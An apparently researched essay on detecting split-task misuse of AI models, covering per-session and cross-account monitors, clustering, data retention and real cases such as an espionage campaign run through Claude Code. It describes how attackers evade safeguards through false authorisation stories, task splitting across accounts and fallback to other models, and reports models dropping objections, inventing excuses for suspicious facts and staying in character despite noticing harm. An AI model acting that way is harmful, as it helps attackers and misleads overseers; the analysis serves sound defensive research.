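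The inequality is sound under its assumptions, but it compares monitors that interpret what they read perfectly. An actual monitor may accept an innocent explanation. The chain from goal to log also leaves out that users choose their next request after seeing the last answer. More importantly, Magnet is meant to establish what the user can now do, which may be quite different from what the user intends. For example, an honest investigator who collected samples of every part of a prize fraud would have all four marks without any harmful intent. A fraudster would have none if the model refused every request, even though the intent was obvious.

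The comparison between Magnet and the compressed history is inconclusive because the two monitors differ both in what they read and in how they summarise it. Pramod and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by giving two monitors the same conversations and similar instructions. They asked one about the intent of the tasks as a whole and the other about the agent's latest action. The two did about equally well on split tasks, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.95.

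The two monitors differed greatly on prompt injections, in which someone other than the user plants a malicious instruction. The monitor that judged intent had an AUC of 0.52, and the one that judged actions had 0.985. Every transcript in this part of the test contained the planted instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignored it. A monitor that checked for malicious content therefore found it in both harmful and harmless transcripts. Judging actions is thus the more general method, but this only partly supports *Magnet*, since judging one action differs from keeping an inventory across sessions.

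Pramod and colleagues then copied the harmful runs up to the first harmful action and had the agent refuse at that point. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the version that judged intent flagged 95% of these runs, and the version that judged actions flagged 47%. The intent version gave the refusal itself an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. The researchers count all these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. A provider might reasonably consider some of them correct, since the user had sought something harmful and might try again elsewhere. Capability seems the better guide for deciding whether to release the next answer, but a refused attempt may be important evidence for deciding whether to close the account.

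### Finding the moment when harm begins

A flag is of limited use if it comes after the harm is done, but most tests count a harmful run as caught no matter when the monitor flags it. Pramod and colleagues proposed a stricter test based on a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal.

Suppose that an agent working for the prize fraudster drafts the letter in message 10, announces in message 18 that it will post it, and starts collecting the fees in message 31. A draft harms nobody, so the window runs from message 18 to message 31. A first flag at message 10 is early, and one at message 35 is late. In symbols, the window is

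W = [E, O_exec]

where E is the first harmful commitment and O_exec is the action that carries out the goal. The monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within W. For split tasks, the window had a median length of ten messages.

The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, which included split tasks, prompt injections, refusals and harmless work. On split tasks, the monitors that judged actions using the whole conversation separated harmful from harmless runs well, with an AUC of about 0.95. But with Gemma 4 as the monitor, even the best set-up, in which one call to the model picked out suspicious quotations and another judged them, placed its first flag inside the window in only 49.5% of harmful runs. The sequential monitor that judged intent caught the most harmful runs overall, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 16.6% of harmful runs.

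These percentages are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold after seeing the results. With thresholds fixed in advance, the best set-up fell to 37.8%. The sequential monitor that judged actions fell from 43.3% to 21.4%, below the monitor with no memory, which stayed at 33.4%.

Almost all the badly timed flags were early. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, which the definition excludes from the window. One was a plain mistake, and in the other two the monitor was arguably right and the label too late. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the best result from 49.5% to 63.3%. The exact start of the window is also uncertain. When a second model labelled 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same starting message as the first model in only 27.

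Many of the early flags therefore fell on users who were preparing something harmful, and a provider might want those flags. But honest users also draft letters and look up addresses, and a monitor sensitive enough to react to preparation will interrupt some of them. All the results above allow a monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless runs. The researchers also tried a 2% limit on Gemma 4 for three of the main monitors, each on split tasks and on prompt injections. In five of the six cases, no threshold met the limit without switching the monitor off altogether.

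## Experiments on monitors that compare many accounts, and the limits of what a company can see

A monitor that checks each user separately can't connect the pieces of a task when they arrive from a dozen accounts. In 2025, Brown and colleagues proposed a buffer of suspicious requests that assumed each user had a stable identifier, though they acknowledged that attackers might rotate accounts. In 2026, several of the same researchers built an attack that spreads its pieces over many accounts, along with a cross-account monitor to catch it. Their experiments test whether a provider could find such an attack in its own traffic. Even a perfect cross-account monitor would miss anything the provider never receives or doesn't keep.

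### A distributed attack

Brown and colleagues built their attack by adapting ARTEMIS, an existing multi-agent program for security testing. In the attack, an open-weight supervisor directs frontier agents as workers. A database stores the workers' results, and a separate tool periodically checks whether the supervisor has solved the task. The supervisor was usually gpt-oss-120b, and the workers ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers treated the workers as if they belonged to different accounts.

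On ten hard exercises from CyBench, the supervisor with ten workers solved 40% when it described the jobs plainly and 36.7% when it hid their purpose. With 20 workers, it solved 20%. More workers may be harder to coordinate, though ten exercises are too few to be sure.

The researchers first tried an ordinary per-session monitor, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. It caught essentially every attack at modest false-positive rates when all the pieces came in one conversation, but only 20% of the distributed attacks. The distributed attacks also completed more than twice as many actions before the monitor reacted. On average, the monitor stopped a single-conversation attack while the attacker was still gaining access to the target, whereas a distributed attack could run almost to the end. GPT-4.1 mini is a small, fairly old model, and a stronger judge might recognise more from a fragment.

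### Grouping similar sessions

The obvious remedy is to compare sessions with one another, but the number of comparisons grows very quickly. Among n sessions, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

A million sessions contain about 500 billion pairs. If a language model could judge a pair for a hundredth of a cent, judging them all would cost $50 million. Comparing pairs might not be enough, because some attacks only become recognisable from three pieces. A million sessions contain about 167 quadrillion groups of three.

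Brown and colleagues' monitor instead sorts sessions into clusters as they arrive, and looks closely only at clusters that seem suspicious. When a request comes in, a per-session monitor reads it together with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model then turns the text into a vector e, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each existing cluster has a centre c, which is roughly the average of its members' vectors. The system looks for the cluster with the largest value of

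e · c

which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. If even the best match falls below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the best match, and the centre of that cluster moves slightly towards it.

Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious texts, without duplicates. The system adds up the k highest scores on the list:

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k

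The system calls a language model if the total passes a threshold and each of the k scores is above a minimum, or if the new request looks suspicious by itself but not enough for an immediate refusal. The language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious texts from the cluster and decides whether to allow it. All other requests go through without this step.

Suppose, using invented settings, that k is 3, the total must reach 1.2, and each score must be at least 0.3. In the prize fraud, one account asks for a letter about a prize and a fee, a second asks for instructions on paying the fee, and a third asks for a reply to a winner who has doubts. The requests score 0.4, 0.35 and 0.5. None would attract much attention alone, but they would probably be grouped in the same cluster, and their total of 1.25 would trigger a review. A request for the letterhead would more likely be grouped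 with other design jobs, so the monitor would not connect it to the rest.

The method therefore depends on the pieces resembling one another. Brown and colleagues say that the method helps when the pieces leave enough repeated, related evidence. Pieces of a computer attack often concern the same target, so they may be easier to group than pieces of a fraud.

Clustering also greatly reduces computation. If a million sessions form 10,000 clusters, the system compares each new request with 10,000 centres instead of a million sessions. These comparisons are quick arithmetic, and the slow language model processes only a few requests. In the experiments, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the per-session monitor.

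### What the monitor caught

The researchers hid 50 distributed attacks among a much larger number of harmless conversations taken from records of coding agents and web assistants. They repeated the test with five different samples of harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations that contained a refusal.

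| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1 to 87.2 | 2.35 to 3.09 |
| 10 | Per-session | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Per-session | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Clustering, more sensitive setting | 85.0 | 4.30 |
| 100 | Per-session, more sensitive setting | 85.0 | 9.01 |

Clustering did better at every setting, but not by a huge margin. With 50 attacks, the difference between 65.8% and 55% is about five attacks. The per-session monitor's 75% is also far above its 20% in the first comparison, which used a narrower set of tasks, so clustering's advantage evidently depends a good deal on how researchers set up the test.

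The monitor also reacted sooner. At a hundred to one, the slowest-caught attacks completed 25.4 harmful steps, down from 37.2. This measure counts a missed attack at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks rather than catching others earlier.

At a provider with 10 million conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean refusing something in about 147,000 harmless conversations. If 100 conversations belonged to attackers, as in the earlier example of rare misuse, the harmless conversations with a refusal would outnumber the attackers' conversations by nearly 1,500 to one. Since the monitor refuses requests itself, the provider wouldn't need a large team of reviewers, but the mistakes would affect its users. If mistakes were spread evenly, someone who had 20 conversations a day would get an unjustified refusal every three or four days.

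False alarms would probably not fall evenly across users. Thirty students on a security course might all work on the same assignment from their own accounts. Their requests would be similar and somewhat suspicious, and would come from many users, as in a distributed attack. The judging model is instructed to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one, and its instructions include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work. The researchers classed hacking exercises as forbidden to have something realistic to detect, and they don't suggest that providers adopt the policy.

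The harmless traffic in the test was also fairly easy to tell from the attacks, because most of it had nothing to do with security. A hundred to one is still a very high rate of misuse. Pramod and colleagues observe that misuse is rarer in the real world than in the benchmarks built to study it. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of clustering shrank as they added harmless traffic, and they did not test rates close to one attack in 100,000 sessions. A provider could perhaps improve the odds by clustering only sessions that already looked a little suspicious or concerned a dangerous subject, but this would risk discarding the most innocent-looking pieces of an attack.

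### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six of the paper's authors then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and each request's assigned cluster, and could erase the monitor's memory of their activity whenever they wanted to start again. Few real attackers would have these advantages. The targets were security exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but the weaker attacking models generally could not, so a success would show real misuse uplift.

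In the exercise, the system sometimes put pieces of one attack into neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and sometimes kept ambiguous examples for so long that they caused many false alarms. To fix this, the researchers made the monitor check several related clusters at once and show the judge only the most suspicious texts, without duplicates.

The monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers had not expected. People who attempt jailbreaks tend to reuse variations of the same attempt, even when they switch accounts, and the variations end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose early and then levelled off. The monitor also caught 82% of 644 sessions in which attackers tried to manipulate the judging model through the text it read, and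 all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation.

This benefit depends on the attacker making many attempts. Six people who make 100,000 attempts leave far more traces than an attacker who succeeds on the third. The same exercise also guided the repairs, so its success rates are not an independent test of the finished monitor. Brown and colleagues state that stateful monitoring "does not solve distributed misuse". An attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces, or who has a strong jailbreak, can still hide evidence and finish part of a task.

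### Conversations that nobody keeps

Providers commonly store business customers' requests for about 30 days to detect abuse. They let some customers opt out through an arrangement called zero data retention, so a monitor has no past sessions from those customers to compare. The two companies whose rules changed most in 2026 disagree about whether to keep this exemption for their most capable models.

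Anthropic's rule of June 2026 requires data from the company's strongest models to be kept for 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule changed nothing for people with personal plans, whose conversations the company already stored. It also covers businesses that use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Data from Amazon's Bedrock service stays in Amazon's cloud and data from Google's platform stays in Google's, so the records of a single model's use are spread across several companies' infrastructure.

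By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires it to be kept. This also limits how far back a monitor can search, unless the company keeps scores or summaries after deleting the text.

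OpenAI still offers zero retention to eligible business customers on its frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system to connect such conversations. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems examine it there and send OpenAI only the category and severity of any risk they find.

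OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until the paper appeared, nobody outside the company could check the claim that the system traces patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the text. The system does not apply to personal ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

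Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company had predicted that mandatory retention would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention, and acknowledged that the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that the company developed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Customers can store the activity data in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, its rules for these models allow eligible customers to use the generally available ones, the Fable models, with zero retention for their own internal applications.

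In Anthropic's design, warnings go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. This works well when a thief has stolen a bank's login details or one of the bank's agents has started to misbehave. It works much less well when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the warning. Large banks are unlikely to be attackers, and Anthropic's filters on individual requests may still catch some parts of a harmful task. OpenAI's design handles malicious customers better because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it.

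Neither announcement explains how a system would connect fragments from two different customers. If each customer's data stays under that customer's keys, a monitor can compare all of one bank's sessions but may be unable to compare them with anyone else's. An alert that gives only a category and a severity would not show whether two moderately suspicious customers were working on parts of the same task. Comparing data across customers is possible in principle, because some cryptographic methods allow comparisons between encrypted records, but neither announcement suggests that either company intends to use them.

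### Linking conversations and people

Personal accounts pose a different privacy problem, because the provider already has the text. A person may discuss a divorce in one conversation, a medical test in another and a dispute with an employer in a third. Each conversation is sensitive, and together they form a record of that person's life. Cross-account monitoring also links people who never agreed to be associated with one another.

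Anthropic built its tool Clio to study conversations in bulk with less intrusion. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The tool then groups the summaries by subject and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a description of each remaining group and checks it for private information. An analyst can learn, without reading any of the users' questions, that many people ask for help with tax forms.

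The minimum group size that protects a lone user with an unusual problem would also hide an attack that used only a few accounts. The provider must also be able to identify accounts to stop anyone. When Anthropic banned the network of spam accounts it had found with Clio, someone had to trace the description of the group back to its members. A tool like this can delay the point at which staff look at individuals and reduce how many they look at, but staff must still look at some.

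Clio was also designed for periodic analysis. Brown and colleagues considered regrouping all past conversations in this way but judged it too slow and expensive for live traffic, so their monitor updates its clusters one request at a time. Their judging model also reads excerpts from the original conversations, which offers less privacy than Clio's summaries.

Neither system needs users' identities to work. Identity matters more when the provider responds, because banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another within minutes. In the red-team exercise, six people used an average of about 190 user IDs each. The test let them create IDs freely, but the result still shows how poorly the number of accounts can reflect the number of people.

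Stricter identity checks would make new accounts harder to open. They would do less to prevent the use of stolen accounts, which Anthropic says figured in some of the misuse it saw in 2026. If someone steals a hospital's account, a monitor may treat odd requests as legitimate because they come from a hospital. Checks would also exclude people without suitable documents and deter those with good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone asking how to leave a violent partner. A provider could exclude and deter fewer people by requiring proof of identity only for its most dangerous capabilities.

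### Fragments outside the company

No provider can monitor an open-weight supervisor running on the attacker's own computer, and a capable supervisor may not need hosted workers at all. When Brown and colleagues replaced gpt-oss-120b with GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model, it solved 90% of the ten exercises alone, and adding GPT-5.2 workers with disguised jobs did not change that result. Even a flawless monitor of GPT-5.2's traffic would not have reduced the attacker's success on those exercises. Monitoring can prevent misuse only where hosted models are still more capable than open-weight ones.

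Other fragments may be on a competitor's servers. The main channel between competitors is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information the agreement covers: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats to the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security.

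According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, its member companies have shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and plan to try sharing with companies outside the Forum. This is useful, but most of it concerns attacks that a company has already recognised. A piece of a split task contains no jailbreak and exploits no flaw in the model, so the company that receives it has no reason to report it. Even a recognised fraud might fall outside the members' information-sharing agreement, which they deliberately limited to the most serious risks.

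If one company does recognise an attack, it can share details that might turn up elsewhere, such as an internet address or the name of a known group, to help a competitor find related accounts. But two fragments of the same task may have no text in common. Without such details, finding the other fragment would require one company to search another's conversations, or a third party to search both companies' conversations. That would be far more intrusive than anything the Forum describes.

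Companies also have reasons to withhold information. The Forum had to design its exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, and it warns that members will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Banks, by contrast, must report certain suspicions to the authorities.

Still, competitors have cooperated to detect activity hidden in ordinary traffic when it threatened their own business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect customers who collect a model's answers in order to train a rival model. Each question can look as innocent as a piece of a split task. But the copying probably involves very large numbers of requests, which makes it easier to notice than a dozen questions from a fraudster.

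Governments have so far added little to these arrangements. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detailed wording is weaker. In it, the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm, including between AI companies, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy of the text, lists nine governments and nine companies. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the Forum's other three members. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak.

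In the text, developers also acknowledge the risk when people remove safeguards from open-weight models, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open development. The text doesn't say how they should do this, and sharing incident reports would not reveal what somebody does with a downloaded model.

### How much monitoring is justified

Comparing more conversations can reduce the number of innocent users a provider disrupts. When set to catch 85% of the attacks in the hundred-to-one test, the per-session monitor refused something in 9% of harmless conversations, while the clustering monitor did so in 4.3%. OpenAI likewise argues that wider context helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse. A question about a dangerous bacterium may look less suspicious when a monitor has access to the months of ordinary laboratory work around it. A provider that cannot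 connect sessions can still make split tasks harder by refusing more of the pieces, but it would also refuse people with honest uses for them.

The main civil-liberties objection is that the provider has to store and compare everyone's conversations to find a few attackers. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and political opinions, and some will stop if they think a system is looking for patterns in what they write. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI monitors activity with human reviewers as well as automated systems. Courts and governments can demand the stored records, and later management can find new uses for them. The technique used to group the pieces of a computer attack could also be used, just as easily, to group the organisers of a protest.

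Clustering across accounts raises a further objection because strangers' conversations can affect how the system treats a user. The system may review a harmless request with a score of 0.4 only because attackers have recently written something similar. If the judging model then refuses the request, the user cannot effectively contest the decision, because much of the evidence is in other people's private conversations. OpenAI's promise that customers can investigate alerts in their own records helps only when the evidence is in those records.

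In Brown and colleagues' design, the immediate consequence is the refusal of one request, and the judging model can still let it through. A ban or a report to the police would be much harder to defend on the same evidence. Unjustified refusals in 147,000 conversations a day might be acceptable to stop attacks on hospitals, but not to stop spam. This is a reason to limit cross-account comparison to a few very serious harms and to models that add something an attacker couldn't get from an open-weight one. Anthropic's retention rule partly follows this principle. It applies only to the company's most capable models, but it covers ordinary customers of those models as well as suspicious ones.

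Such limits are hard to set sensibly using false-positive rates from simulated traffic. Providers could measure how often their monitors interrupt harmless work, and how many of those interruptions affect people such as security researchers and biologists. They could publish these figures without revealing how the monitors work.

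## Reports of split tasks in real attacks

All the measurements so far come from simulations. The main evidence about real attacks comes from reports that AI providers and security companies publish on the cases they find. These reports describe attackers who split tasks among sessions and models, and many others who got help without splitting them.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case is a spying operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

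The attackers built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person entered a target, and the program had Claude carry out the attack as a series of technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own. The program tracked the attack's progress and collected the results across sessions.

The attackers told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. This was plausible because companies hire such firms to try to break into their systems. The attackers withheld their real purpose, which was to spy on organisations that had not agreed to any test.

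The campaign combined task splitting with deception, and outsiders can't judge which mattered more because Anthropic published none of the prompts. Anthropic says that the individual jobs hid the wider malicious context. But it also says that Claude kept its working context across sessions for several days, sorted stolen data by intelligence value and documented the attack from start to finish. Claude therefore had much more to go on than the designer in the prize fraud, who saw one order for a letterhead. The material showed plainly that a break-in was under way, and only the false story made it look authorised. In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic calls the method jailbreaking.

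Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. They could do this because every Claude session had passed through Anthropic. A single request might have looked like routine security work, but at the peak the attackers made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person. (The summary originally said thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) The mismatch between the data going in and the text coming out also suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

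In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and the targets matched the presumed interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that could not be made public.

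Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attacking and decided what to steal, making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage, but it must have used a measure other than time. In one of the report's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed its work for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person reviewed its work for five to twenty minutes. People's share of the time in these examples would be only about 3% to 5%.

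The estimate also appears to leave out the work of building the attackers' program. People did that work, and Klein called it the hardest part of the system. Even so, Klein thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

### What outsiders could check

Security researchers criticised the report. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records to find out whether the same group has attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders can already detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies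 and research labs.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. Her question is about misuse uplift, and the published evidence isn't enough to answer it. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security software, so a skilled group could have done at least part of the work without a model. Claude also hindered the attackers at times by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or by presenting public information as a discovery. Murray suggests that such errors may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

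Others questioned the motives of the people involved. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built something private, and suspected that they wanted to be seen. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a US senator worried about the case that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. LeCun didn't identify anything false in Anthropic's report when he made that remark.

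MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, now has an entry on the campaign that describes the group as likely connected to China. The entry restates the published account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Anthropic had direct access to the traffic, so it could see what the attackers asked for and what Claude did. It had less basis for saying who they were or how much damage they caused, and its report doesn't name the victims, so nobody else can easily ask them. The report is good evidence that someone attempted a large attack by giving a model small jobs under a false story, but poor evidence of how much better this worked than the alternatives.

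### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study based on attackers' own records. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep a log of the user's prompts on their computer. The attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

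Talos describes its collection as "a significant corpus" but doesn't give the number of logs or attackers. For some cases it gives the number of sessions, which ranges from two very long ones to 64. In one case Talos recovered no conversations, only the operator's instructions to the AI and the resulting tools. The study is a set of case histories and can't be used to estimate percentages.

Talos found that most of the attackers didn't need sophisticated techniques to get models to comply. One of the most common methods was to claim to own the equipment under attack. Other attackers said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its software. Splitting risky work across sessions and files was also effective, though Talos doesn't say how many attackers did it. Talos lists ownership claims first, although *Cybercriminals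 Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) emphasizes splitting in its headline.

Some attackers got a model's help without splitting the task. In one case, an operator wanted to send bulk email about an "account update" to millions of addresses. The model objected that many of the recipients had no account and that the plan was close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the service. Although it had all the relevant facts, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the claim was false.

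In another case, an operator with little understanding of programming claimed to be testing how well a home network could withstand a flood of traffic. The model built a basic tool for the test. It objected repeatedly once it became clear that the operator controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then the operator had the tool. A monitor reading the whole conversation would also have discovered the tool's purpose too late.

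Some attackers switched models when one refused to help. A Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade one model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The operator then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly, and in at least one case the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The first model's refusals delayed the attacker, but after the switch its provider, if it had one, could no longer see what the attacker was doing.

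The models refused some requests. In one set of logs, a model demanded written authorisation before it would attack a live website and declined to make a fake form for stealing passwords. But in other sessions with the same operator, it went ahead after a short assurance such as "it's my own site".

This is partly a failure of the models, but the problem is also hard. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models have to support people who look for security flaws for a living. Talos often had the logs of an entire project and still couldn't always tell whether the operator was working for a client or had invented one. In at least one case, the operator appeared to be a legitimate researcher with a real contract. Better monitoring across sessions would not fully solve this, because the sessions may not show whether a website's owner has agreed to a test.

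The study's clearest example of a split task is Hephaestus, an attack toolkit. Mascellino credits the analysis of it to the firm Oasis Security. The toolkit divided the work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole objective. Talos found that the operators had broken into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign that the models had resisted.

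That is what one would expect if splitting works, but the study had no comparison in which one agent received the whole objective. Models elsewhere in the study accepted flimsy stories, so they might have accepted the undivided task too.

### Copying a model one question at a time

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In the case Anthropic reported, almost any single request could have come from an honest customer.

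All the numbers in the table are minimums. The three companies' totals add up to about 16.6 million exchanges, consistent with the "over 16 million" Anthropic reports. MiniMax accounted for more than three quarters of them. Each account averaged about 690 exchanges, which would be unremarkable for a busy programmer. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added newer and much larger figures.

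| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not included | 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | not included | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not included | 400,000 in 20 days |

An example prompt from Anthropic asks for careful data analysis with clear reasoning, which any office might request. Such prompts became suspicious because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Investigators linked the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other technical data. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed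 the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers.

The customers were breaking Anthropic's rules before they sent any requests, because the company doesn't sell Claude in China and the accounts were fraudulent. Some of the prompts also tried to extract Claude's private reasoning, which Anthropic tries to prevent. But the content of most of the other requests gave no reason to refuse them, and a filter that judged each answer separately would have been right to allow it.

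The copying depends less on each individual task than a typical decomposition attack does. The prize fraudster needs the letter, the letterhead and the mailing, and the fraud fails if any one of them is missing. A company copying a model can lose a thousand exchanges with little effect on the result. The copying also requires so many exchanges that it is easier to detect than a split task.

Detection didn't stop the copying, though. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

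The harm is also more open to dispute than in a case of fraud or burglary. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could end up in military and surveillance systems. But Anthropic is also the commercial victim and the source of the figures, and it uses the case to argue for restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China.

### Work divided among sessions and companies

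Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. According to Anthropic, the group hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed the full intent. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong, which suggests that the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever put a working weapon into service.

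In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic describes the requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches as individually mundane. But the user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A monitor that checked each session separately would have had no grounds to flag a request for a quote. Because the briefings stated the purpose, a monitor that looked across sessions wouldn't have needed to infer it from the separate requests.

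Two further cases involved several companies' models. A Chinese app studio advertised its more than 20 dating apps as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles were AI characters. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 characters, which talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the characters' messages. A small model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to make the apps seem authentic, and an image model made profile pictures.

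Anthropic says that the studio deliberately gave the providers separate roles. This may not have been an attempt to hide anything, since an image model can make pictures and Claude can't. Either way, none of the providers saw the whole business. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, in which people knowingly talk to a character. But, crucially, these users thought they were talking to a person because of the apps' advertising. The providers might not have discovered this even if they had pooled all their records.

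Still, in a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some with users who were seriously ill or in distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

The other case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked Claude from helping with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists use American models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Claude later wrote much of the code for an extended version of the fallback, because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended any harm.

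This was more automatic model switching than task splitting. The competitor received the most sensitive requests, while Claude continued to help with other parts of the work, such as editing. If a provider tightens its rules, the riskiest requests may therefore just move to a company with looser ones. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies affected, but the operator regained access within days.

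### Which attacks become public

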